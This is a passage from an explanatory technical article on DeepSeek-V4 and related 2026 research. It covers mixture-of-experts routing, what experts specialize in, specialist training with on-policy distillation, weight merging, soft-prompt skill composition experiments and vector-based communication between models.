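| Fixed table, similar tokens share an expert | 23.90 |
| Fixed table, similar tokens go to different experts | 23.17 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |

The vocabulary had about 8,000 tokens, so the random table gave each expert around 125 unrelated tokens. This worked better than the learned router or grouping similar tokens together. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens need the finest distinctions, which are easier to make with separate weights. A fixed table also keeps each expert's share of tokens from changing during training. Choosing experts by position was no better than having no experts, so the choice still has to depend on the content.

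Routing can therefore be useful without tracking meaning. But the experiment was small, and learned routing did better in some other tests, including one on a model with five expert layers of 16 experts each (23.00 against 23.21) and one on a model with a vocabulary of about 267,000 tokens.

A fixed table is also hard to balance. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) found that the load becomes less even as the number of experts grows. In V4-Pro, an even split would send each expert 6/384 of all tokens, or about 1.6%. If commas made up 4% of a text, each of the six experts assigned to commas would get at least two and a half times that share, however the table assigned the other tokens.

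Early layers are probably the best place for a table because even learned routers choose experts mostly by token there. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared the experts that process the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about code. The experts were largely the same in the first layer and overlapped less in later layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that the token's identity dominates the choice of experts in the input layers but not in the middle ones.

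Context can matter a great deal elsewhere. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which used extremely small experts, found that 86% of the experts for a given token changed with the context. DeepSeek uses learned routers in all the remaining layers of V4.

### What experts respond to

Most of the evidence suggests that, despite their name, individual experts do not specialize in subjects such as chemistry or law. Studies disagree about what they do instead.

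Herbst, Wermter and Lee gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert's output was strongest and had it describe the expert in one sentence. For most of the hundreds of experts they examined in three models, a second model could use the description to pick out passages in which the expert was active. The descriptions were usually narrow. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes chemical names after fragments such as "-amine". A few descriptions were closer to a field of knowledge, such as patents and legal documents. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in small operations rather than whole fields, even when an operation occurs in only one field.

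Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde found experts to be more mixed. For each expert, they identified the 20 text features that best predict whether the router will select it, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 topics. An expert with a single domain would have all 20 features in one topic, and random assignment would spread them over 16.6 topics. On average, an expert's features covered 10.8 topics in OLMoE, a small open model, and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. The features are somewhat more alike than they would be by chance, but they cover many unrelated subjects.

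Both studies examined OLMoE, so the difference probably comes from what they measured. Herbst and colleagues described each expert when it had the most effect, whereas Lasy and colleagues looked at what leads the router to select it. An expert could have one main function and many minor ones.

Balancing may be one cause of the mixture. If a training batch contains only a few documents, most of its tokens concern a few subjects. To use all the experts evenly, the router has to spread tokens about the same subject across many of them.

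Differences between domains do appear in the individual units, or neurons, inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined these neurons in six models. For each of several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code, they picked the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15–24%. The overlap expected by chance is about 6%.

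On average, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons that were important for only one kind of text. Routers tended to send that kind of text to those experts, but those experts also handled other kinds. This helps explain why researchers who look only at routing disagree about whether experts specialize by domain.

Experts also divide by language, more strongly in some models than in others. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly routers favoured each expert for Hebrew and for English. Routers in a Nemotron model favoured 27% of the experts for one language over the other, compared with 56% in a Qwen model.

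Other experts seem to be useful for almost everything. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A small "standing committee" of experts received most of the routing weight in every subject. It seemed to handle syntax and the structure of the reasoning, while experts outside it supplied knowledge of particular subjects.

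A mixture-of-experts model does not reliably use the same experts even for the same problem. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* took solutions that 60 reasoning models had written to 30 competition maths questions and recorded which experts processed them in three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same question by two different reasoning models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts. This was about as many as solutions to two different questions by the same reasoning model shared, so the way a solution was written apparently mattered as much as the problem it solved.

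### Removing experts

In standard models, keeping only the experts for one domain, such as mathematics, and deleting the rest works badly. It would work if each domain had its own experts. *EMO* tested a standard model with 128 experts per layer, keeping only those that the router used most for a given subject. Scores on subject exams fell by about 10 percentage points with a quarter of the experts kept, and by about 15 with an eighth kept.

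The measured effect of removing experts also depends on whether the model is tested on prompts or on answers. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts, regardless of topic. It rose substantially on the answers that followed, so a test on prompts alone would have suggested that the missing experts were nearly useless.

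Deleting a moderate share of individual neurons does less harm. Zhou and colleagues kept the most important 75% of neurons across all experts and preserved 91–98% of the original performance on average. Keeping 50% reduced the models' memory needs by 36–43%.

Developers can also train experts to specialise by domain. In the *EMO* model, the router picks a pool of experts for each training document, and every token in the document must choose its eight experts from that pool. Because a document usually stays on one subject, the same groups of experts keep learning similar material without anyone labelling the documents by subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min also had to balance the load over many documents at once, because balancing over a few would have forced each document's tokens to spread across more experts.

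The resulting model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active. Keeping only a quarter of its experts lowered its score by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. Five examples from a subject were enough to find the right experts. When the researchers grouped tokens by their routing, they found groups such as prepositions and proper names in the standard model, and groups such as health and US politics in the *EMO* model.

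The full model was close to the standard one but slightly worse on four of the five sets of tests. It scored 12.0% against the standard model's 13.9% on grade-school maths problems, but 42.8% against 42.4% on MMLU. These are low scores by current standards, and the method may behave differently in a model as large as V4.

### Competencies or cheaper computation

A single expert only turns one vector into another and cannot answer a question, so it is more useful to compare a mixture-of-experts model with a dense network than with its best expert. In the *EMO* experiments, a dense model with 1 billion parameters scored 33.0% on MMLU after training on 130 billion tokens. A standard mixture-of-experts model with the same number of active parameters and the same training scored 37.5%. The extra experts therefore improved the model with roughly the same computation per token.

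Expert weights helped less than the same number of weights would in a good dense network. In Roller and colleagues' tests, a deeper dense model with 755 million parameters reached a perplexity of 22.72, against 23.16 for a model of almost the same size with a hashed expert layer. But the dense model used all of its weights on every token. Experts provide part of the benefit of a large network with about as much computation as a small one.

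This describes the layers in V4 better than "a combination of competencies" does. The experts divide the work, and in the later layers the division is not arbitrary. But most experts do something too narrow or too mixed to count as a competence, and a fixed table can replace the router's choice in the first three layers. The groups of experts in the *EMO* model come much closer to being competencies, since the group for mathematics can work without the rest. Training one group further by itself and putting it back improved the full model, though not to the level of the group used alone.

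At a later stage, DeepSeek trained whole specialist models for competencies that a person would name, such as mathematics and coding, and then merged them into one model, V4.

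## Training specialists separately and merging them: how DeepSeek-V4 was finished

To finish V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in domains such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. It then trained one more model, the *student*, to reproduce what the specialists do, and released only the student.

### Why a laboratory trains specialists first

Reinforcement learning needs a different set-up in each domain. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but a coding agent needs an isolated environment to run commands in, and creative writing needs a judge with a list of criteria. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOPD* that a laboratory can train specialists in parallel, each with its own settings, and that a failed run in one domain does not disrupt the others.

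Training on several domains at once can also make them interfere, because they all change the same weights. A step that improves coding may worsen maths. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi, 2026) calls this the "see-saw" effect. Ma and colleagues measured it on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They trained a specialist in each of three domains, then tried to reproduce the specialists' improvements in one model. Training that model on instruction following, then maths, then software engineering reproduced 98% of the improvement in instruction following but only 57% in maths. Its maths got worse during the software engineering stage. Mixing the three domains in one run reproduced 88% of the specialists' improvements on average.

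Mixed training does not always cause interference, though. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, tried it on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, with two sets of domains, and it reproduced 92.3% to 103.5% of the specialists' improvement. The more dependable reason to train specialists may therefore be that a laboratory can develop each domain independently. With mixed training, changing one domain's recipe can force it to retune the whole run.

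### The two stages

Each V4 specialist started from the base model, which had learned from more than 32 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on examples from the specialist's domain and then applied reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Simple rules or test cases scored answers that were easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek wrote scoring guides, had the model grade its own answers, and trained the grading with reinforcement learning too. It also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for long answers.

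In the second stage, the student generates its own answer to a prompt, such as a maths problem. The maths specialist then computes how likely each possible next token is at every position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. This is called *on-policy distillation* because one model is trained on the outputs of another (distillation), using text the student wrote itself (on-policy). For its previous model, V3.2, DeepSeek used mixed reinforcement learning at this stage.

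The training system still has to match each prompt with a specialist. Most systems of this kind use a label for the prompt's domain, according to *MOPD-Router* (2026). After training, the specialists and the matching are no longer needed, so a user's request cannot go to the wrong specialist, and one model has to fit in memory instead of ten. V4's expert layers still route every token, but these experts do not correspond to the specialists. However, DeepSeek cannot swap in a better coding specialist without training the student again.

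### The loss, with a two-word example

The student's training minimises

*L*(θ) = sum of *w*ᵢ*D*(π_θ ‖ πᵢ) over all specialists *i*

Here θ stands for the student's weights, π_θ for the probabilities the student gives to the next token, and πᵢ for the probabilities specialist *i* gives. The number *w*ᵢ sets how much that specialist counts. *D* is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At one position in the text, with *p* for the student and *q* for the specialist, it is

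*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = sum of *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)) over all tokens *v*

Suppose the student is solving an equation and the next word can only be "add" or "divide". The student gives each word a probability of 0.5, while the maths specialist gives "add" 0.9 and "divide" 0.1. The loss is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the specialist's.

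This version is called the *reverse* KL because the student's probabilities come first, where older forms of distillation put the teacher's first. If the specialist gives both words a probability of 0.5 and the student gives "add" 0.99, the reverse KL is 0.64. If the student gives both words 0.5 and the specialist gives "divide" 0.01, it is 1.61. The loss therefore penalises a student mildly for neglecting one of several good options, but strongly for often picking words the specialist rarely uses.

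The exact loss sums a term for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of computation with a real vocabulary. Qwen3's has 151,646 tokens, according to *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026). A faster estimate uses only the token the student wrote. In the first example, that gives −0.59 for "add" and 1.61 for "divide". The two average 0.51, but each is far from it. DeepSeek reports that such noisy estimates often make training unstable, so it computes the full sum. To save memory, it stores only the specialist's last internal vector at each position and rebuilds the probabilities from it when needed.

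Another shortcut sums over only the most likely tokens, which introduces bias by ignoring the rest. Meng and colleagues corrected this by adding back the token the student generated whenever it fell outside that list. A student with 4 billion parameters then averaged 45.1% on seven maths tests, compared with 40.7% with either shortcut alone and 47.7% for its teacher. They did not test the full sum, so it is unclear how much accuracy DeepSeek gains by using it.

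### Practising on its own answers

A laboratory could instead fine-tune the student on texts that the specialists wrote. The student would then learn how to continue from good steps but get little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If it drops a minus sign while solving a problem, the specialist's texts may contain nothing similar, and further errors can follow. When the student writes the text, it trains on the specialist's probabilities for what comes next, including after the missing sign. If the specialist would go back and check, the student learns to do the same.

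This creates a feedback loop, because each update changes the student and therefore the text it trains on next. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) analysed this loop. If the student's answers become incoherent, the specialist acting as its teacher has to correct text unlike its own, and its corrections become unreliable. Weak students did better when they first trained on texts written by the teacher.

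A better teacher does not always help, either. Hong and colleagues compared teachers for students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The teachers that worked well were models of the student's own size that had gone through reinforcement learning. Larger models from the same family scored higher on benchmarks but transferred little to the students. DeepSeek's design resembles the successful pairings, since its specialists and student come from the same base. Ma and colleagues also found a shared origin critical for stable training.

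On-policy distillation's advantage over copying texts may be smaller than it seems. Xie and colleagues kept only the teachers' successful answers and tuned the settings of each method separately. Fine-tuning on those answers then recovered about as much of the specialists' improvement as on-policy distillation did. It took 26 GPU-hours against 383 with one set of domains and 18 against 416 with the other, not counting the computation needed to generate the teachers' answers. Outside the specialists' domains, on-policy distillation lost slightly less, an average of 2.5 points against 3.6. The largest student had only 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to V4.

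### How closely the student matches its teachers

Xiaomi published a detailed comparison for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters that it trained in a similar way. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives scores for the student before and after distillation and for the best teacher on each test. Some of them are:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
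| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student matches or slightly beats its teachers in maths and programming. It can beat them partly because Xiaomi's default method also rewards correct answers directly, rather than relying on imitation alone. But the student gained less than a third of the web-research teacher's advantage, and its creative writing got worse.

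The web-research teacher was the only one in the comparison trained by fine-tuning alone, without reinforcement learning, which may partly explain Xiaomi's result. *Train4Merge* (2026) compared the two kinds of teacher in three domains and found that students of the reinforcement-learning teachers averaged 60.0%, against 59.0% for students of the fine-tuned teachers, even though the fine-tuned teachers were better on average. That one-point difference is too small to account for Xiaomi's result alone.

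In the experiment with three domains, Ma and colleagues found that on-policy distillation reproduced 94% of the specialists' improvement, with little variation between domains. It also needed only about 25,000 instruction-following prompts and 30,000 software prompts to approach the specialists, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain. A specialist provides feedback on every token, whereas a test of the final answer provides one score for thousands of tokens. The saving looks smaller once the specialists' own training is included.

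### When one teacher crowds out another

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) show in *Open-MOPD* that a student can fall well short even when every prompt goes to the right specialist. They started from a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters and trained specialists in maths, coding and instruction following. When each specialist answers only the questions in its own domain, the three together average 32.35. This setup is the always-right router from the example of models A and B, and its score is the standard for the merged model.

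| System | Maths | Coding | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 |
| Student, plain distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
| Student, Open-MOPD | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |
| Three specialists, always-right router | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 |

Plain distillation recovered only 35.6% of the improvement from 25.67 to 32.35. Three separate students with one teacher each averaged 31.55, so the shortfall came from combining the teachers.

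Gao and colleagues found evidence against their initial suspicion that the specialists gave the student conflicting training signals. The specialists' probabilities for the student's token differed by more than a factor of about 2.7 on just 0.62% of tokens, and leaving out the tokens where they differed most made the student worse.

The length of the answers mattered far more. Answers in maths and coding averaged about 10,500 tokens and those in instruction following only 409. Instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts, so its share of the tokens was

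(0.203 × 409) / (0.203 × 409 + 0.797 × 10,500) ≈ 1%

Every token counts equally in the loss, so the instruction-following specialist had almost no influence. How much each specialist influences the merged model therefore depends both on the weights *w*ᵢ in DeepSeek's formula and on how the training software averages over long and short answers.

Open-MOPD makes three changes. It weights the tokens so that each domain counts equally, then shifts weight towards the domains in which the student is still furthest from its specialist. It also recalculates the student's probabilities after each update instead of reusing old ones. Shifting weight towards domains the student had nearly mastered made training collapse at step 74.

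With all three changes, the student recovered 83.4% of the improvement. Some of that came from switching to larger batches of answers at the same time, since plain distillation with the larger batches reached 29.28. The three changes therefore account for about 2 of the 3.2 points gained. The result comes from a single small model.

### Tasks outside the training data, or that need two skills

A student can match its specialists on familiar tasks and still lose ability elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B by training maths specialists on three datasets and distilling each into a student. On tests close to the training data, the students reached 97.1% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, they averaged 8.6 points below the original model.

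The specialists had lost 11.4 points on those problems, so the students inherited a smaller loss. A student distilled from several specialists scored 11.2 points below the original, and a model trained with mixed reinforcement learning scored 15.7 below.

Wang and colleagues then taught the student two skills on separate data and tested it on tasks that need both at once.

| Skills taught separately | Combined task | Original model | Student |
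|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, agent work | SWE-bench Verified | 6.63 | 8.05 |
| Maths, long documents | DocMath | 55.38 | 60.63 |
| Maths, long documents | GSM-Infinite | 50.88 | 49.75 |
| Coding, long documents | LongBench-v2 Code | 44.00 | 44.00 |

The student's score rose from 83.4 to 95.5 on grade-school maths and from 40.5 to 56.2 on long documents, but of the two tasks that combine these skills, one improved and the other got slightly worse. Across the three pairs of skills, the student scored 23.8% below the best teacher on combined tasks. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the teachers in this part were stronger outside models rather than specialists made from the student's own base. The comparison with the original model is more informative, and it showed that combining skills did not reliably help.

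Mixed reinforcement learning did not clearly solve the problem. It scored 46.00 on coding with long documents but 7.79 on SWE-bench Verified, and averaged about one point less than distillation on the combined tasks.

Broader training data helped more. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger teacher and drew 10% of the data from a wider collection, the student beat the original model on all five maths tests. They also used the original model as an extra teacher on coding prompts while a maths specialist taught maths. This raised the student's score on AIME 2025 by 6.7 points and lowered its score on grade-school maths by 0.2 points. DeepSeek's specialists cover many more domains than these experiments did, which should limit the losses, although training on many separate skills does not guarantee practice at combining them.

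### Other laboratories

Several other developers have adopted the method. *MOPD-Router* lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 as well as V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds KAT-Coder-V2. According to Gao and colleagues, Kimi K3 learned from nine teachers, divided by domain and reasoning effort.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, including one for safety and one for declining to answer. Each has 250 billion parameters, too many for all twelve to fit on the chips at once, so the software keeps one loaded and swaps in another when a prompt requires it. Xie and colleagues report that Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also combine specialists, but by fine-tuning on the specialists' texts.

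Most of these models date from 2026. In 2025, DeepSeek had already trained specialists for V3.2, and the company Cohere had merged the weights of separately trained models to make Command A.

### Adding weights or keeping modules

The ways of joining trained models differ in how much the models must have in common.

| Method | What the parts must share | What users run |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on specialists' texts | A language the student can learn from | One model |
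| On-policy distillation | A vocabulary, and preferably a starting model | One model |
| Adding or averaging weights | An architecture and a starting model | One model |
| Keeping modules side by side | Vectors that every module can use, usually through a common base model | Several modules and a router |

*Task arithmetic* joins specialists by adding up what each has learned. For every weight in the network, it calculates

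θ_merged = θ₀ + sum of *c*ᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀) over all specialists *i*

where θ₀ is the weight's value in the starting model, θᵢ its value in specialist *i*, and *c*ᵢ a number the developer chooses. Suppose a weight starts at 1.0 and ends at 1.3 in the maths specialist and 0.9 in the coding specialist. The changes are +0.3 and −0.1, so with both coefficients at 1 the merged weight is 1.2. Plain averaging gives 1.1, because it halves each change. The sum only makes sense if a given weight plays the same role in every specialist, which is why they need a common starting model.

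Averaging three specialists keeps only a third of each one's change, and it recovered 33% of the improvement in experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues. Task arithmetic recovered 86% in Ma and colleagues' experiment and 72% in Gao and colleagues', where, without any further training, it did twice as well as plain distillation.

How well merging works depends on the size of the model and the skills involved. Xie and colleagues recovered 99.0% of the specialists' improvement in a model with 8 billion parameters, but 87.3% in one with 1.7 billion. Merging worked better for specialists in maths, instruction following and agent work (96.6% on average) than for specialists in three kinds of agent work (87.9%), whose skills overlapped more. Computing the merged weights took minutes on an ordinary processor, but choosing the coefficients required tests on GPUs.

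Developers can also use both methods. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes merging the weights of five image-and-text specialists, then using the merged model as the student in on-policy distillation. If the specialists come from different starting models, developers can't merge their weights, but distillation may still work. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the student copies how each teacher's outputs changed during that teacher's training, rather than the outputs themselves.

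Separately trained parts can also remain distinct within the combined model. One method, Branch-Train-MiX, trains copies of a model on different domains and turns their feed-forward networks into the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Gao and colleagues explain that another method, BTS, leaves the specialists unchanged and trains small layers to connect them.

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, uses such a design to let organisations contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model, keeps that model's weights fixed, and trains a new feed-forward network beside the public one on its own data. The fixed weights keep the vectors compatible, so modules from organisations that never worked together can operate in one network. The combined model needs more memory than a single merged one and depends on its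 router, but its operator can later remove an organisation's module without retraining, which DeepSeek cannot do with a specialist it has distilled into V4.

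## An experiment in which skills that work alone fail together

FlexOlmo's modules can work together because each organisation trains its own module against the same fixed weights. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests whether this approach is enough to make much smaller parts work together. The researchers trained several skills separately for the same fixed language model, then asked the model to use two at once. Nearly every skill worked alone, but almost all the pairs failed.

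### Skills made of twenty vectors

A language model starts by looking up a vector for each token in the prompt. A *soft prompt* is a short block of extra vectors that goes in front of the user's input and doesn't correspond to any words. Training adjusts these vectors until the model performs the task. The model itself stays *frozen*, meaning that its weights do not change. Each skill in this experiment was a soft prompt of 20 vectors.

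Six skills transform strings of digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps the digits in each adjacent pair, which turns 66473782 into 66747328. To combine them, the researchers put the shift block first, then the swap block, then the original digits, and the model had to write 66747328 directly. Six other skills edit a record containing a name, a city and a total, for example by doubling the total. The researchers always supplied the right skills in the right order, so the model didn't have to plan which to use or when.

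The models used for the digit tasks had already learned seven simple operations, such as reversing a string. They were then trained on each new digit skill alongside some of these operations, but never alongside another new skill.

### One call and two calls

The model either receives both blocks together in one call or applies the skills in two separate calls. With two calls, it applies the first skill and writes out the result, which becomes the input to a second call with only the second skill.

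| Task | Model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits | Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

Mean accuracy in one call was therefore at most 7.6%, compared with 88.2% to 100% in two calls. The 88.2% includes a training run in which one skill never worked properly. Without that run, that mean is 98.1%.

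Multiplying the skills' separate accuracies, as in the earlier example of a chart reader and a calculation, would predict about 88% accuracy for digits on the 7-billion-parameter model and 100% on the other three models. These predictions are wrong because the second skill changes how well the first one works.

Two calls also use more computation than one. For digits, the prompts totaled 58 tokens instead of 49, and the runs took 1.61 to 2.06 times as long. The second call starts from a written intermediate answer and handles only one block, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters most. But a single call provides enough computation for two operations. When the researchers paired a new digit skill with one of the familiar operations from its training, median accuracy was 100% in both orders on every model.

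*Skill Neologisms* (Berthon et al., 2026) reported that separately trained skills can combine in one call, but it pooled results from the two orders of each pair, which can hide how much the order matters. When the researchers in this experiment repeated that test with their own skills, one order scored 12.5% to 13.6% and the other 44.0% to 89.8%, although both orders have the same correct answer.

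The errors do not suggest a single cause. With digits, most wrong answers differed from what either skill would produce alone. With records, the model usually made the first edit and left out the second.

### Replacing a partner

One possible explanation is that anything between a skill and its input disrupts the skill. When the researchers shifted the input's position numbers by 20 without inserting anything, 63 of 66 trained digit skills almost completely stopped working. They then retrained the skills with random vectors or neutral text between each skill and its input. On the smallest model, every retrained skill tolerated 20 random vectors, but median accuracy for pairs was still only 0.3%.

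The researchers next trained each skill beside other new skills, whose blocks they kept fixed. This worked very well until they replaced those blocks.

| Partner block in the test | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| The block used in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| A new block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| A block for an operation left out of training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are medians, and every retrained skill and replacement block scored at least 90% alone. If the shift skill trains beside one swap block, replacing that block with a second one usually makes the pair fail, even though the second block gives the right answers alone. The two swap blocks start from identical vectors and differ only in which examples they trained on.

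The researchers conclude that "task proficiency does not specify a compositional interface". Training rewards a block for producing the right answer when used alone, and many different sets of 20 vectors can do that. Training does not determine how the block will affect another one. With two calls, the interface is a string of digits, so any swap block that writes the correct digits can replace any other.

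The evidence for this is narrow. The researchers designed the replacement test after seeing earlier results and ran it on two small models with one training method. All the tasks are synthetic, the largest model has 7 billion parameters, and none of the models could reason step by step before answering. To look for the cause, the researchers copied internal states from a working run into a failing one. This raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases on the smaller models, but no single location in the networks worked consistently. Without a known cause, it is hard to predict whether much larger models would have the same problem.

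### Repairing a pair

Retraining one block of a failing pair on eight examples of the combined task raised the median accuracy of digit pairs to between 4.0% and 52.3%, depending on the model and training run. But the retrained block's accuracy on its own task fell to between 1.2% and 23.0%.

Mixing in eight examples of the original task kept the block's own accuracy between 88.9% and 98.9%, though this version trained on twice as many examples. With 1,024 combined examples and the same kind of rehearsal, 26 of 27 pairs reached at least 95% on each of the three smaller models, and no skill lost more than 5 points. So repair can work with enough data for the pair.

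The repair did not carry over to other pairs. On the smallest model, the researchers repaired the second skill with several first skills, using 256 examples for each pair. Accuracy was 90.4% on those pairs and 10.4% with a first skill left out of the repair, compared with 5.7% before any repair. A library of 50 skills has 2,450 ordered pairs, so repairing each pair separately would soon become impractical.

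### Skills written as documents

The researchers also wrote each record-editing skill as a text document with a procedure and two worked examples, similar to how products such as Agent Skills store skills as text. Given two of these documents in one call, the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.0% for two soft prompts.

Documents worked best when the edits concerned different parts of the record. For those edits, one call scored only 3.8 points below two calls, while the gap for soft prompts was 97.8 points. But the documents interfered on all six pairs where the order of the edits matters, such as adding 5 to the total and doubling it. On the smaller models, they interfered on most of the pairs that could be tested.

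Some of text's advantage comes from the extra information in the documents, since accuracy fell to 43.2% without the worked examples. Text also uses more tokens, about 405 for a pair of documents compared with 101 for soft prompts. Loading all six documents instead of the two needed cut accuracy from about 70% to 39%, so a system with many written skills still needs a way to choose which ones to load.

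### Passing vectors between models

A soft prompt sends vectors into one model. Other researchers have tried sending vectors between models instead of text, because writing text is slow and may leave out useful information. Liu (2026) surveys 18 such methods in *Beyond tokens* and estimates that one token can carry about 15 to 17 bits, while a model's internal vector for a token has room for more than 40,000. The second figure is a storage capacity, and the receiving model may be able to use very little of it.

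Many of these methods pass on the *KV cache*, which holds a *key* and a *value* from each attention layer for every token a model has processed. To process a new token, each layer compares it with all the layer's stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. A model that receives another model's cache can use that model's processing of a text without waiting for it to write anything.

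Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connected different models by training a *fuser*, a network that translates one model's cache for another. Both models first read the same question. At each layer *n*, the receiver's new cache is

*R*ₙ + *F*ₙ(*R*ₙ, *S*ₘ)

where *R*ₙ is its own cache, *S*ₘ is the sender's cache at the matching layer *m*, and *F*ₙ is the fuser. The researchers match the last layers of the two models first and work backwards. If the models split text into different tokens, software finds the sender's token that best covers each of the receiver's. A learned switch at each layer can turn the transfer off. Both models stay frozen while the fuser trains on 500,000 general examples.

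With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, the average scores on four multiple-choice tests were as follows.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Sender alone | 41.6% |
| Sender writes a text message to the receiver | 42.6% |
| Receiver fused with a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Receiver fused with the sender | 48.0% |

The combination scored 6.4 points higher than its best component and 5.4 points higher than the text exchange. On one test it took 0.45 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 seconds for the text exchange. But the receiver gained 9.5 points when its partner was a copy of itself, so most of the improvement did not require a second model with different knowledge. The fuser has 478 million parameters, nearly as many as the receiver, and it was trained, while the text exchange had no equivalent training.

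### A method without training, and a retest

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) avoided training by making every agent a copy of the same model. Their system, LatentMAS, has four agents: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Instead of writing text, each of the first three feeds its final internal vector back in as its next input, repeats this for a set number of steps, and passes its cache to the next agent. The solver then writes the answer.

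The final vector first needs converting, because a model represents tokens differently at its input and output. If *W*_in and *W*_out are the tables of token vectors at the two ends, LatentMAS multiplies the final vector by

*W*ₐ ≈ *W*_out⁺ *W*_in

where *W*_out⁺ is a pseudo-inverse, the nearest available thing to dividing by *W*_out. If the two tables are identical, *W*ₐ changes almost nothing. Zou and colleagues report that this four-agent chain was 14.6% more accurate than a single agent on average and 2.8% more accurate than the same team using text. It was also about four times as fast as the text team.

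In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors lowered accuracy. They added a comparison in which the last agent received the earlier agents' instructions but not their vectors.

| System | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Team instructions, no messages | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Team with text messages | 80.6% | 83.0% |
| Team with vectors | 72.9% | 64.2% |

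Most of the loss came from coding. On the HumanEval+ test, Qwen3-8B with vectors scored 29.9%, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 80.5%. Qwen3-8B has different input and output tables, and the matrix converted poorly between them. Removing the matrix largely restored the model's performance, although Zou and colleagues had found that it helped.

The two groups also used different settings. Yang and colleagues fixed the number of vector steps at 20, while Zou and colleagues tuned their settings. On medical exam questions, however, the two groups got similar results for Qwen3-4B with vectors, 66.3% and 66.7%. The single agent's scores differed much more, at 47.7% in the original test and 68.0% in the retest. At least on those questions, the original gain seems to come mostly from the single agent's low score.

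Even a real gain may not come from the message's content. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced each message with one that the sender had produced for a different question. On a set of maths problems, vector messages improved Qwen3-4B by 15 points, and 8.33 of those points remained after this swap.

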